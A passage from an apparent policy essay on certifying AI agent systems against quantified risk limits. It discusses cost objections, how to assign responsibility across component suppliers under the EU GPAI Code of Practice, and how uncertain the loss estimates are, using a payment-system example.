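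The operator can reduce the cost by making the worst losses impossible. If the bank never lets more than 5 million dollars leave the account in a day, the payment company only has to test the bank's limit, not the agents' behaviour on 75,000 days. Operators can also reserve full tests for dangerous systems. Nagaraj and Lee would rank agents by how long they act without human review, how reversible their actions are and how much they can reach. Regulators can ask for records instead of running every test themselves. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a company that updates its models every week and gives them wide permissions probably couldn't afford full certification, so it would have to accept slower updates or narrower permissions.

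The second objection is that responsibility may be hard to assign. When many agents contribute to a failure, there may be no decisive mistake, because the harm can come from many actions that were each reasonable. The supplier of each component can point out that its component passed. Existing rules only partly resolve this. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, interprets the Code's requirement that a provider assign four tasks: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These tasks are assigned within a single provider, and they don't determine who is responsible for a system that combines models from several providers.

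It seems reasonable to make whoever connects the components responsible for the system limit, since they choose the combination and can test it. Suppliers would still be responsible for giving accurate figures and announcing changes. Nagaraj and Lee suggest assigning each limit within a company in the same way. The finance department would own the limit on lost money and the privacy office the limit on exposed data, while the board or a regulator would set the cap on irreversible harm. In a federated system, the participants would have to agree on an owner in advance. The objection still applies in an open environment, where nobody can take the role.

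The most serious objection is that the figures look more exact than they are. Several are guesses, and mistakes can multiply. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, multiplying the average probability, severity and reach of harmful actions gave an expected loss of 838 dollars per session. The true figure was 1,775 dollars, because attacks made all three worse at once. People who approve systems also know they can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do. According to the Australian report, many systems never get beyond experiments because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe or guarantee.

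Anyone who approves a system without these numbers is still assuming that its total risk is acceptable. A certificate can at least separate measured figures from assumed ones and show how much the result depends on each assumption. In the payment example, if shared shocks come once in five years instead of once in ten, their ES doubles to 40,000 dollars. The original total then rises from 85,000 to 105,000 dollars, and the system fails. A daily limit on the agents' combined losses could change that result, but measuring the refund agent more precisely couldn't.
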